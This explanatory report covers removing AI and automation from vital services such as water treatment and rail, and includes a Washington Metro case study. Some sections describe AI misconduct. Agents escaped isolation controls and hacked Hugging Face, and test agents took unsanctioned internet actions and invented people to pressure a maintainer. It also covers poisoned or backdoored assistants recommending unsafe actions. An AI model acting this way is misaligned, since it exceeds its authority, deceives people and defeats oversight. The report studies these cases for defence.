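# Taking AI and automation out of safety-critical services: what it costs and where it has been tried

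## What it means to take AI out of a vital service

Water supply, electricity, railways, aviation and hospitals all depend in part on machines that measure, forecast, advise or act without waiting for a person. These machines range from simple switches to AI systems that learned their behaviour from data. One proposed protection against their failures is removal, which can mean keeping them out of the steps on which lives depend, taking them out where they are already in use, holding them within narrow limits, letting people overrule them, or preparing people to carry on without them. Whether removal lowers the total harm is disputed, because automation prevents some human errors but adds failures of its own. Both sides of the dispute need to know what leaves the service, what stays, and who does the work afterwards.

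### A water plant, step by step

A hypothetical town waterworks draws water from a river and adds chlorine to kill microbes. Too little leaves the microbes alive, but too much adds to by-products that researchers have linked to bladder, liver and colon cancer, as Monsia, Young and colleagues note in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026).

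A service chain is the series of linked human and technical steps that delivers a vital service to the people who depend on it. In a town's water supply, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine left in the treated water, and a demand forecast estimates how much water the town will use over the coming hours. A controller calculates how much chlorine to add, a valve releases it, and an alarm sounds if the reading leaves the safe range. An operator watches all of this and is responsible for the result. A step is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cut off an essential supply. The sensor, controller, valve and alarm clearly qualify. The forecast is borderline, because a poor one usually wastes electricity on pumping, but a bad enough one on a hot day can empty the storage tank.

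The controller multiplies the flow by the target dose, so 400 cubic metres an hour at 2 milligrams per litre needs 800 grams of chlorine an hour. Organic matter in the river water uses up part of the dose, say 1.2 milligrams per litre, and the remaining 0.8 protects the water on its way through the pipes. If the sensor reads 0.6 instead, the controller adds the missing 0.2 to the dose and opens the valve to supply 880 grams an hour.

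An automated controller is any device or program that acts on equipment without waiting for a person, whether or not it learns from data. An expert system is software that advises or decides by applying rules from human specialists, such as "if the river has turned cloudy since the last reading, raise the target dose". An AI model is a system that learned its behaviour from data, and examples range from a hospital risk score to a large language model. The categories overlap, because an AI model that moves a valve itself is also an automated controller.

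| Step | Expert system | Automated controller | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Rules that flag an implausible reading | Automatic sampling and cleaning | Detection of slow sensor drift |
| Demand forecast | Rules of thumb for heat and holidays | None | Forecast learned from past consumption |
| Controller | Rules that choose the target dose | Flow multiplied by dose, corrected by the sensor | A network that sets the dose itself |
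| Valve | None | Motor that holds the ordered position | None |
| Alarm | Rules that rank alarms by urgency | Switch that stops the plant at a fixed limit | Detection of unusual patterns |
| Operator | Step-by-step advice | None | A language model that answers questions about procedures |

The AI column mixes current uses with research. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It places predictive models on or near the equipment and language models mostly in the business offices. The research includes *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which applied prediction methods from reinforcement learning (training software by trial and reward) to a real drinking-water plant, as a step towards control that adapts by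 itself.

Monsia and colleagues went on to control chlorine injection, but only in simulation, because live water networks are too critical for experiments. Their neural networks used readings from 17 chlorine monitors and two flow meters and could change the injections at five points every five minutes, or 1,440 settings a day. In their introduction, the researchers call human control of such a network practically infeasible. That may be right for a whole town's pipes, but they did not test it, and it does not show that the job needs an AI model. Successful entries in the 2025 competition that supplied their simulated network ranged from rule-based systems to deep reinforcement learning.

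### Five forms of removal

Exclusion, the most severe form, means deciding never to use a system for a given step. The utility might rule that no AI model will ever set the chlorine dose. The plant then runs as before, with an operator choosing the target and the ordinary controller multiplying flow by dose. Exclusion can apply to one step and not others, so the same utility may still buy an AI forecast. It can also apply to one kind of system. For example, CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

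Withdrawal means switching off or removing a system already in service. Suppose an AI model has chosen the target dose for three years and the utility pulls it after a run of doses that nobody can explain. The plant ends up where exclusion would have left it, but getting there is harder. The utility has to reinstate the old dosing rules, and operators who have not chosen a dose for three years must do so again, including at night and on Sundays. If the utility has cut those posts, it has to fill them first.

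Limited authority is a fixed bound on what a system may do. The bound may confine a model to advice, so that an operator reads its suggestion and enters the dose. It may instead cap an amount, such as letting the model shift the chlorine feed by no more than 10 percent, which keeps the feed between 720 and 880 grams an hour. Under ordinary conditions, even the worst error within that range leaves 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the water. After a storm, however, organic matter may use up 2.5 milligrams per litre. The model can order a dose of at most 2.2, so the water leaves with no chlorine unless a person steps in. A bound can also apply in only one direction. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* rule allows equipment to shut down a treatment process by itself if people restart it, though certain enclosed groundwater plants may start automatically.

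Human override is a person's power to overrule or disconnect the system while it runs. Here the AI model still controls the dosing, and the operator takes on the new task of watching it. The hardware needed is modest, consisting of a switch from automatic to manual and a way to set the feed by hand. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Chemical application* section, for example, requires chemical feeders that work in both modes. Intervening in time is harder. CISA and its partners warn that when AI acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. A chlorine error may build up slowly enough for a person to catch it, but some electrical disturbances need a response within milliseconds.

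Manual fallback, the mildest form, is a prepared way for people to keep the service going, usually at lower capacity, if the system is lost. It doesn't change normal operation. At a water plant that loses its system, operators test the water with a hand kit, read the dose off a printed table and set the feeder themselves, possibly at reduced flow so that they can keep up. This takes equipment, written procedures and staff within reach. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), drawn up jointly by ten US states and Ontario, call for three things at river and lake plants that run unattended: staff who can work every piece of equipment by hand, a certified operator on standby at all times, and a visit by a certified operator at least once a day.

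When an AI model fails, simpler automation can take over before a person has to. CISA and its partners ask for mechanisms that revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation. At the water plant, the obvious replacement for a failed AI model is the plain controller with a fixed target dose. The operator then supervises the controller and doesn't have to adjust the valve by hand. If the plant loses both the model and the controller, it needs far more workers.

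A neighbouring classification helps to mark the edges of these terms. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four ways of combining people with AI in critical infrastructure:

- Human out of the loop: the system runs without routine intervention, inside preset safety limits.
- Human on the loop: a supervisor can interrupt it, which corresponds to human override.
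- Human in the loop: nothing happens without a person's approval, which is limited authority of the advisory kind.
- Human in command: people fix the goals and limits in advance, which resembles a cap on the dose.

All four modes assume that the AI is present and working, so they don't cover exclusion or withdrawal. Sharma and Pursiainen expect a single service to use several modes at once, and the forms of removal can be combined in the same way. An ordinary design might include a capped model, an override switch and a rehearsed fallback.

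### Safe states and common-cause failures

How much a fallback has to achieve depends on whether the service has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without causing harm. An aircraft in flight has none, and the water plant has one only for a limited time. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board requires automated plants to shut down on every major alarm, forbids them to restart by themselves, and asks for enough stored treated water to cover the stoppage. If the tank holds ten hours of supply, the operators have ten hours to find the fault or begin dosing by hand. After that, the town has no water for drinking or fighting fires.

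Fallback also fails if the original fault disables it too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose the plant's only chlorine sensor sticks at 0.8 milligrams per litre. The controller makes no correction, the alarm stays silent and the operator's screen shows a normal level, while the real level may be zero. All three protections relied on the same sensor. The standby feeder that the Virginia Administrative Code requires for essential chemicals would cover a broken pump but not this fault, because both feeders would run on the same false reading. A daily hand test with a separate kit would expose the fault.

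Where the shared weakness is software, engineers can add a backup control built from wiring, relays or mechanical parts, which no software fault can disable. At the waterworks this could be a hand-operated feeder, along with a flow switch wired directly to the chlorine pump to cut its power when no water is moving. This protects only against software faults, so a relay connected to the stuck sensor would act on the same false reading as the program it replaced. A system without AI can also still depend on software. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international standards work on putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and such a function may well be an ordinary program that has bugs.

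### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Taking AI out of a service is one of several ways to respond to AI without changing the technology itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces a causal path from the development of a system through its spread and use to an initial harm, and then to the wider impact. Measures at the start of the path change which systems exist and who can get them. Later measures, which the paper calls adaptation, take the available systems as given. Among these, avoidance reduces potentially harmful use, defence reduces the initial harm when such use occurs, and remedy reduces the damage that follows.

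One of Bernardi and colleagues' worked examples, a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, is similar to the water plant. The initial harm is that AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and no person can oversee them effectively. Limits on automating such decisions count as avoidance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping these limits until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. Rules that require a human in the loop count as defence, and disempowering a harmful AI decision-maker counts as remedy. In everyday speech all of these are defences against AI failure, so "defence" needs some care when used in its narrower technical sense.

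In this scheme, exclusion is avoidance, human override is defence and withdrawal is remedy. Limited authority can be avoidance or defence, depending on the limit. A cap on the valve denies the system full use of an actuator, which Bernardi and colleagues class as avoidance, while a duty to obtain the operator's approval is a human-in-the-loop rule and so closer to defence. Manual fallback fits best under remedy, since it resembles the backup power for hospitals that they list there in a separate example about cyberattacks.

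How a measure is labelled depends on which harm is chosen. If the harm is under-chlorinated water leaving the plant, withdrawing the model at the first odd reading prevents it, and withdrawal is a remedy only if it comes after bad water has gone out. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise specifying the use, harm or impact before classifying any measures. They make no claim about the merits of the measures they list, so the scheme shows only when a measure acts.

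### Why older automation supplies most of the experience

Most experience of running a vital service without one of its machines comes from conventional automation and ordinary software, such as train control, autopilots, power-grid controls and hospital records. These systems mostly follow instructions that engineers wrote, and an engineer can usually trace a wrong output to an instruction, a part or a wire. AI models differ in ways that directly affect their removal. CISA and its partners list drift, meaning that a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data, and opacity, which slows diagnosis and recovery. Language models can also fabricate answers, and they may answer the same question differently each time because their builders usually add some randomness.

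Suppose a new factory upstream of the waterworks changes the river. The plain controller keeps multiplying flow by dose, the residual falls, and the operator can see why. An AI model may keep producing doses that look plausible but suit the river as it was before. Records of how often conventional controllers fail, and how quickly staff notice, are therefore a weak and probably optimistic guide to AI models.

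Experience of the human side should carry over better, because operators with a hand kit and a printed table face much the same task whichever program has stopped. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills as a risk of AI, as it is of other automation. The term "AI" can still mislead, because their definition is broad enough to include ladder logic, the relay-style programs that have long run industrial equipment. Saying that a plant "works without AI" therefore means little unless the reader knows which system its owners mean.

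Older automation often took over work that people had been doing, so a utility could go back to doing it by hand. But nobody ever set five injection points by hand every five minutes, day and night. If a town came to rely on an AI model for that and then removed it, the utility would have to accept coarser control or find a simpler machine.

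## Which failures removal prevents, and when it lowers total harm

Removing AI or automation means coarser control or extra staff every day, and the failure it guards against may never happen. Its value depends first on which failures it can prevent. Four matter most: one fault that affects many sites, an attacker who manipulates the system, an AI agent that exceeds its authority, and dependence so great that nobody dares to switch the system off. The evidence on these failures comes from ordinary software outages, an attack on a water utility, tests of AI agents, and worked scenarios. None of it comes from an AI model failing while running a vital service.

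### One fault at many sites

Suppose 100 towns buy the same AI model to set their chlorine doses, and the vendor sends out an update with a flaw that appears only when river water is warm. In the first heat wave, all 100 plants add too little chlorine. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, traces this kind of exposure to the AI supply chain, meaning the training data, model weights, cloud services and update channels behind a system. Organisations that seem independent may share all of these.

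Sharing a model between towns changes the pattern of failures more than the average number. Suppose a hundred towns each rely on a model that has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one town fails each year and its neighbours can send water tankers. If the towns share a fault, the average is still one town a year, but all hundred fail together about one year in a hundred, and no neighbour has water to spare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that expected losses add up the same way whether or not failures are linked, but the losses themselves may grow when one failure makes another harder to contain. A hundred simultaneous failures can therefore do more than a hundred times the harm of one.

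A town that excludes the model avoids the flaw and can help the others, although its decision doesn't protect them. Limiting the model's authority also helps, since a cap on the dose keeps the error small at every plant, as long as the cap isn't in the same vendor's software. Manual fallback is weaker here than it looks. If the 100 towns rely on the same few contractors for standby operators, most of them will find the contractors busy elsewhere.

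Removing AI leaves every other shared component in place. In November 2026, some people suspected AI when disruptions hit three large organisations. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), investigations and company statements pointed to a router installation at the US Federal Aviation Administration, a network-capacity problem at Microsoft and a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase. A ban on AI would have prevented none of these. Removal also does not stop a failure that spreads from one service to the next, which Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish from a shared fault. For example, a power cut will stop the pumps at a waterworks that has never used AI.

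### An attacker who manipulates the system

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a power transmission company that uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operating decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of those sources or with a model update. During a busy period, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and an operator who is overloaded with alarms and short of information accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays the diagnosis.

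Excluding the AI prevents this failure. A rule that the AI may only advise doesn't, because the assistant in the scenario only advised and a person took the final step. Human override helps only if the operator has reason to doubt the advice. A fixed limit on switching, enforced by separate equipment, would help more because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deception.

Sharma and Pursiainen describe a version that is harder to catch, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or plants a backdoor and the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Months of normal behavior are therefore no evidence that the model is safe. Withdrawing the model at the first odd output may also be too late, because that output may be the attack itself.

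Some of the danger remains even after exclusion. An operator who reads the tampered manual directly may make the same mistake. Staff may also keep using AI without permission, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. Their examples include employees who use public chatbots for troubleshooting or incident analysis with no security review and no log. A company that removes a useful assistant may push its staff towards this, and would then still be exposed to the risks of AI but have no record of how staff used it.

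Removing a utility's own AI also does nothing against an attacker who uses AI, because the utility still has an office network and passwords to attack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations, including a municipal water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, the industrial security firm that examined the intrusion at the utility, describes how the attacker used commercial AI models to identify and target the utility's control environment. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT and reports that they sped up reconnaissance, credential harvesting and the writing of malicious scripts. Smart Water Magazine reports that a serious compromise of the office network in January grew into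 an attempt on the systems that control physical equipment.

A broad ban could even make such an attack easier, because defenders use AI too. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues for equipment that people can run by hand, but also for machine-learning detectors that pick out unusual behaviour in control systems and network traffic. Older detectors look for known signatures of malicious software, which an adaptive attacker can avoid leaving. A utility can follow both recommendations if it decides whether to use AI separately for each step of its operations. It can keep AI away from the chlorine valve and still run a detector that reads the data but cannot operate any equipment. Even that detector gives an attacker one more program to deceive, so it helps only if it catches more attacks than it lets in.

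### An AI agent that exceeds its authority

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It exceeds its authority when it does something its owners did not permit. In two cases in July 2026, agents being tested for hacking skills took unpermitted actions against outside organisations.

In the first case, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products.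 Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company's own account is the main source for what happened before and after that week.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the second case in its *Incident Report*. AISI staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

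The two incidents show that some current agents, given a hard task and few barriers, will act against outsiders whom nobody told them to target. Neither incident involved AI running a vital service, and neither can be used to estimate how often one would fail. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

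For a vital service, this matters most when limiting an agent's authority. The institute had not specifically told its agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because that had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. OpenAI had technical barriers, but the agents found flaws in them. A waterworks that tells an agent to leave the chlorine valve alone therefore has much weaker protection than one whose agent has no account, password or network connection that reaches the valve. Physical exclusion is a strong protection against this failure, much stronger than a policy alone.

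Human override worked quickly in the UK case once someone had noticed the unsanctioned behaviour. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The delay was longer at OpenAI, where agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. Either delay would be far too long at a waterworks with ten hours of treated water in its tank.

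The Hugging Face case also shows that removing AI from a service does not protect it from AI that other people run. Hugging Face did not run the agents that broke into it, so a ban on AI in its own operations would not have kept them out. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, an article in the trade publication ITPro, reports a similar case in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. A health service can decide which AI systems it uses but not which ones other people run, so it still needs ordinary security and a way to keep working after a break-in.

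### A system nobody dares switch off

The last failure can begin without a fault or an attacker. Suppose the AI model at the waterworks has chosen every dose for years, and its outputs start to look strange. The operator can switch it off, but if that means the town loses its water, the operator will wait for better evidence, and a faulty model may go on dosing in the meantime.

This effect can be large. In an invented example, leaving a faulty model on does 10,000 units of harm, and switching it off does 6,000 because the plant has to stop. Switching off then makes sense only if the operator is more than 60 percent sure that the model is at fault. With the same model and switch, a rehearsed fallback that cuts the harm of switching off to 300 lowers that threshold to 3 percent.

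Exclusion prevents this kind of dependence from forming, but withdrawal and human override don't, because both mean switching the system off, which people have become afraid to do. Manual fallback restores the option of switching it off, but only while staff keep the skills to work without it.

### The case for removal and the case for bounded autonomy

A proposal known as safe fallback starts from this fear of switching off, since an off switch for a dangerous AI is of little use if hospitals and food suppliers stop along with the model. Regulators would require AI suppliers to prepare, for each important use, a quick change from a dangerous model to a weaker and more trusted one, or to a system without AI. The precedent is hospitals' duty to keep backup power. The economic argument is that the market would prepare too little on its own, because suppliers and their customers collect the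 profits of normal operation while the rest of society bears much of the losses from a very large failure.

In the proposal's main example, a developer receives credible reports that copies of its newest model, which customers use to watch for intruders, are colluding to launch an attack. The developer moves all that work to an older model, with instructions adapted for it, and customers put human specialists on call until engineers have fixed the fault. The developer and its customers have tested these steps in advance. This preparation is also meant to make it easier for governments and rival developers to slow or pause AI development, because a pause would no longer threaten essential services.

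Safe fallback is an early sketch and doesn't specify what each service should fall back to. It also doesn't address the problem that an older model from the same developer, as in its example, probably runs in the same data centres and may have been trained on much of the same data. The older model would help if only the new one had gone wrong, but it would be useless if the developer's systems were down or under an intruder's control. A hospital that wanted protection from that would need a fallback on its own premises.

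Dubber and Lazar make a similar demand in response to a different threat. They worry about military AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves and could spread copies across the world's networks, leaving defenders no single machine to seize. In 2025, they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one. Since nobody could be sure of switching such an attacker off, they want power and water systems that people can run locally when the networks are down or untrustworthy. They also want strict separation between networks, non-digital copies of critical records, manual signalling and recovery plans that work offline. They say this is "not a call for a wholesale return to manual operation". Security guidance has long recommended much of what they propose, and they blame the slow uptake on cost and misplaced confidence in existing defences. Their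 argument applies equally to services that use no AI.

Sharma and Pursiainen propose limiting AI rather than removing it, an approach they call bounded autonomy. They argue that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough. AI copes with the kinds of variation found in its training data but may behave unpredictably in an unprecedented crisis. People are better at interpreting such a crisis, but stress, overload and bias weaken their judgement during it. Sharma and Pursiainen would therefore match oversight to the task, with full automation for balancing electrical loads, a human in the loop for restoring service after a failure, and human command in a disaster. They would give a system more autonomy only where people can observe it, interrupt it and take over in time.

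Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the engineering side of this position. Critical computer systems typically must fail less than once in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot establish. For conventional systems, engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of the design, but they have no such understanding of a system that learned its behaviour from data. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. The guards monitor the AI as it runs and intervene when it leaves the permitted range. If they can't keep the service going, they are meant to make it fail safely, for example by stopping a train before it crashes.

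Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that some guards have to perceive the world. A guard on a self-driving car must recognise other vehicles, which usually takes AI too. A chlorine dose is much easier to guard, because the guard needs only a flow reading, a chlorine reading and fixed limits. Bounded autonomy is therefore most convincing where a few simple measurements define what is safe, and the case for exclusion is stronger where the guard would need the same kind of AI as the system it guards.

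The two camps' positions overlap. Thapa and colleagues define bounded deployment by narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and a way to roll back, and they list fallback procedures among the things a grid operator needs. Most of these measures limit the AI's authority or provide a fallback, so they also count as removal in the broad sense. The remaining disagreement is about failures that nobody foresaw. Society can keep the AI's benefits at little risk if these safeguards would catch those failures too, but otherwise the only protection is to operate without the AI.

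### When removal lowers expected harm

A simple inequality shows what this disagreement is worth. It is an illustration with invented figures, and it describes no real service. In it, "removal" means taking the system out altogether, by exclusion or withdrawal. Removal lowers expected harm when

p × H > n × (e_M − e_A) × h + K

- p is the yearly chance of a large failure that removal would prevent, and H is the harm such a failure would do.
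- n is the number of decisions a year.
- e_M is the error rate without the system, and e_A is the error rate with it.
- h is the harm from one ordinary error.
- K is the yearly harm from lost capacity, such as patients who wait longer because the work goes more slowly.

The left side is the large harm that removal avoids, averaged over the years, and the right side is the harm it causes in an ordinary year. Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the usual engineering definition of risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby give as severity times frequency.

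Suppose a service makes 100,000 decisions a year, and the error rate is 0.15 percent (150 errors) when staff work alone and 0.10 percent (100 errors) when they use an automated system. Each error does one unit of harm, a large system failure does 10,000, and removing the system does not reduce capacity. Removal then adds 50 units of harm a year from routine errors. It lowers total harm only if the chance of a large failure is above 0.5 percent a year, or more than one failure every 200 years on average, because 0.5 percent of 10,000 is 50.

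If the chance of a large failure is 1 percent, leaving the system alone leads to an expected 100 units of harm a year from large failures, while removing it leads to 50 from extra errors. A third option is to keep the system and prepare a fallback. If the fallback averts the whole harm in 80 percent of large failures, the expected harm falls to 20 units, plus the upkeep of the fallback. These totals leave out the 100 ordinary errors that occur under every option.

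The ranking changes with the reliability of the fallback and with the chance of a large failure:

| Yearly chance of a large failure | Leave the system alone | Remove it | Keep it, fallback works 80% | Keep it, fallback works 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 50 | 4 + upkeep | 12 + upkeep |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 10 + upkeep | 30 + upkeep |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 20 + upkeep | 60 + upkeep |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 100 + upkeep | 300 + upkeep |

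At a 1 percent chance, the fallback beats removal only if it works more than half the time, even if its upkeep is free. Drills, spare equipment and standby staff cost money and working hours, and if these come to the equivalent of 10 units a year, the fallback has to work more than 60 percent of the time. A fallback that works 80 percent of the time is the better choice until its upkeep reaches 30 units, while one that works 40 percent of the time is worse than removal even with free upkeep. At a 5 percent chance, a fallback with free upkeep has to work more than 90 percent of the time, so a mediocre fallback is a weaker reason to keep a more dangerous system. If the fallback is untested, the service's owner doesn't know how reliable it is and can't tell which column of the table applies.

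The result also depends on lost capacity and error rates. If removal slows the service enough to do 60 units of harm a year, the total harm from removal rises to 110 units, which is worse than keeping the system when the chance of a large failure is 1 percent. If staff have lost practice and now get 0.25 percent of decisions wrong, the extra errors alone add 150 units of harm, and the break-even chance rises to 1.5 percent. If people make fewer errors than the system and no capacity is lost, removal lowers total harm even without a large failure to prevent.

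p covers only the failures that removal would prevent, so it excludes outside attacks and faults in other software. Suppose a service faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a large failure through its own AI and a further 0.5 percent chance from outside attackers. Removal eliminates the 1 percent, but if it also takes away a detector and the chance from outside rises to 1.1 percent, the total falls only from 1.5 to 1.1 percent. That prevents 40 units of harm a year, less than the 50 that removal causes, so removal no longer lowers total harm.

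The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. An operator bears most of the extra errors and lost capacity but perhaps only a tenth of the harm from a large failure, and the public bears the rest. For that operator H is 1,000, and removal is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a large failure is above 5 percent. Between 0.5 and 5 percent, removal lowers total harm but leaves the operator worse off. Under the safe-fallback proposal, regulators would close this gap.

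One side of the inequality is harder to measure than the other. With 100,000 decisions a year, an operator can learn both error rates fairly quickly, but it would need about 600 years without a large failure to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one is below 0.5 percent. A hundred plants could together accumulate 600 years of operation in six years, but that would be equivalent only if their failures were independent. If all the plants run the same model, a fault could strike them all at once, and six years without such a fault would show, with the same confidence, only that its yearly chance is below about 39 percent.

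## Washington's Metro without automatic driving, 2009 to 2025

After a collision on Washington's Metrorail killed nine people in June 2009, the transit authority switched off the equipment that drove the trains. Drivers then operated the trains by hand for more than fifteen years, apart from a partial return to automatic driving on one line. Few withdrawals last that long or end with the automation restored, so Metrorail is a rare chance to compare one railway with and without part of its automation. Engineers designed that automation in the early 1970s, and none of it learned from data.

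### Two layers of automation

One layer of Metrorail's control system keeps trains apart, and another drives them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, described both in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

The protection layer, called automatic train protection, detects trains and sets a speed limit for each one. The track is divided into blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long, and the system sends an electrical signal through the rails of each block. When a train enters a block, its wheels and axles short-circuit the signal, so it no longer reaches the receiver and the system registers the block as occupied. The system then sends the train a speed command through the rails, such as 55 mph if the track ahead is clear or 0 if another train is too close. If a train gets no command, its limit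 falls to 0 and it stops.

Automatic train operation, the driving layer, starts the train, keeps it within the speed limit and brakes for stations. It begins each station stop about 2,700 feet from the middle of the platform, and coils between the rails update the remaining distance as the train approaches.

A driver sits in the cab in every mode. In automatic mode, the driver only monitors. In manual mode with protection, the driver accelerates and brakes, but the protection layer still enforces the speed limit. A third mode also turns off the protection layer, and Metrorail uses it only when equipment fails.

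### The collision

Shortly before 5 pm on 22 June 2009, a train in manual mode was closely following another towards Fort Totten station when it stopped receiving speed commands and came to a halt. The driver assumed he was too close to the train ahead and waited. In fact, the system was showing the block of track beneath him as empty. It sends speed commands only to blocks that show a train, so his train received none, and the fail-safe response halted it where the system could not detect it.

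The train behind was in automatic mode. Its speed limit dropped from 55 mph to 0 and it stopped too, but 39 seconds later the limit returned to 55 and the train accelerated. Less than a minute after that, it hit the train in front. Investigators found skid marks on the rails and the emergency brake button pressed. The driver and eight passengers died, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

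The fault was in the electronics that detected trains. A transmitter had begun to produce a stray signal that looked like the genuine one. As METRO Magazine reported, the stray signal reached the receiver without passing through the rails, so a train's wheels could not interrupt it.

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, had a similar failure in 2005, when a loss of train detection near Rosslyn station led to two near-collisions. WMATA then developed a better track circuit test that would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about it. Controllers were also unlikely to notice a missing train. Their system produced about 8,000 alarms a week about track circuits that wrongly showed as occupied or vacant, and if the software lost all trace of a train for 30 seconds, it removed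 the train from the screen without an alarm.

The NTSB named the failed track circuit and WMATA's failure to use the better test across the system as the two probable causes, and it did not include automatic driving.

### How the withdrawal missed the fault

Metro's train control system detects the trains ahead and sends a speed command, which either a driver or a computer follows. In 2009 the system failed to detect a train, and WMATA then switched from automatic to manual driving. IEEE Spectrum's *Washington DC Metro Still On Manual Train Controls* pointed out, while the investigation was still under way, that drivers still took their speeds from the same detection system. Someone driving the following train by hand would have seen the same 55 mph command on the console.

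The fault resembles the stuck chlorine sensor at the waterworks, which misleads both the controller and the operator. Unlike the operator, a driver can also look through the windscreen, and may react sooner when already working the controls than when watching a machine. But the crash happened on a curve, and the driver who died had braked too late. Manual driving therefore offered some protection against a repeat, though probably not much. In the inequality from the previous section, preventing another such collision would add little to the case for this withdrawal.

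WMATA could not have kept the railway running by switching off the faulty layer instead. *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026), a report by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the system's independent safety regulator, describes the current rules for driving without that protection. They allow a stranded train to be moved, but passengers must get off at the first opportunity, the train may normally go no faster than 15 mph, and no other train may enter its section of track. The stretch between Takoma and Fort Totten, where the collision happened, is about 1.8 miles long, so a train needs more than seven minutes to cover it at 15 mph, compared with two minutes at 55 mph. If only one train at a time could use that stretch, at most eight empty trains an hour could pass in each direction.

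Repairs dealt with the fault. According to Railway Gazette, WMATA replaced older track circuits with a more reliable model, brought its maintenance into line with the manufacturers' recommendations and gave controllers new tools for checking train detection. These measures protect trains whether they are driven manually or automatically.

At least one line went without full automatic driving even after the main repair. The Federal Transit Administration reported in *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016) that by August 2016, WMATA had replaced enough circuits to bring back automatic driving on the Red Line for eight-car trains at rush hour. Other lines were due to follow in 2017 and 2018 but had to wait until 2025. The Red Line went back to manual driving before automatic driving fully returned there in December 2024.

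### What manual driving cost

Journeys became longer in 2009, and the best measure of the delay is the time saved when automatic driving returned. The Red Line's end-to-end time fell from 70 minutes to 66 and then to 62, according to *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025), a presentation by the WMATA director responsible for signalling. Faster trains complete more trips a day, so in June 2025 WMATA could run the same Red Line service with two fewer trains. Sundaram estimated that WMATA would save about $7 million a year if every line ran automatically and at the higher speeds restored alongside automatic driving.

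There is much less evidence on fatigue, comfort and energy. IEEE Spectrum reported that drivers' contracts let them spend 5 hours and 45 minutes at the controls without a break, on the implicit assumption that the trains would mostly drive themselves. Managers answered that drivers had coped with long manual periods before. WMATA's safety committee chair later promised that automatic driving would bring a better trip and "more environmentally-friendly" operation, but Railway Gazette gives no figures for either. Both benefits are plausible, since a machine can accelerate and brake more evenly than a person, but their size is unknown.

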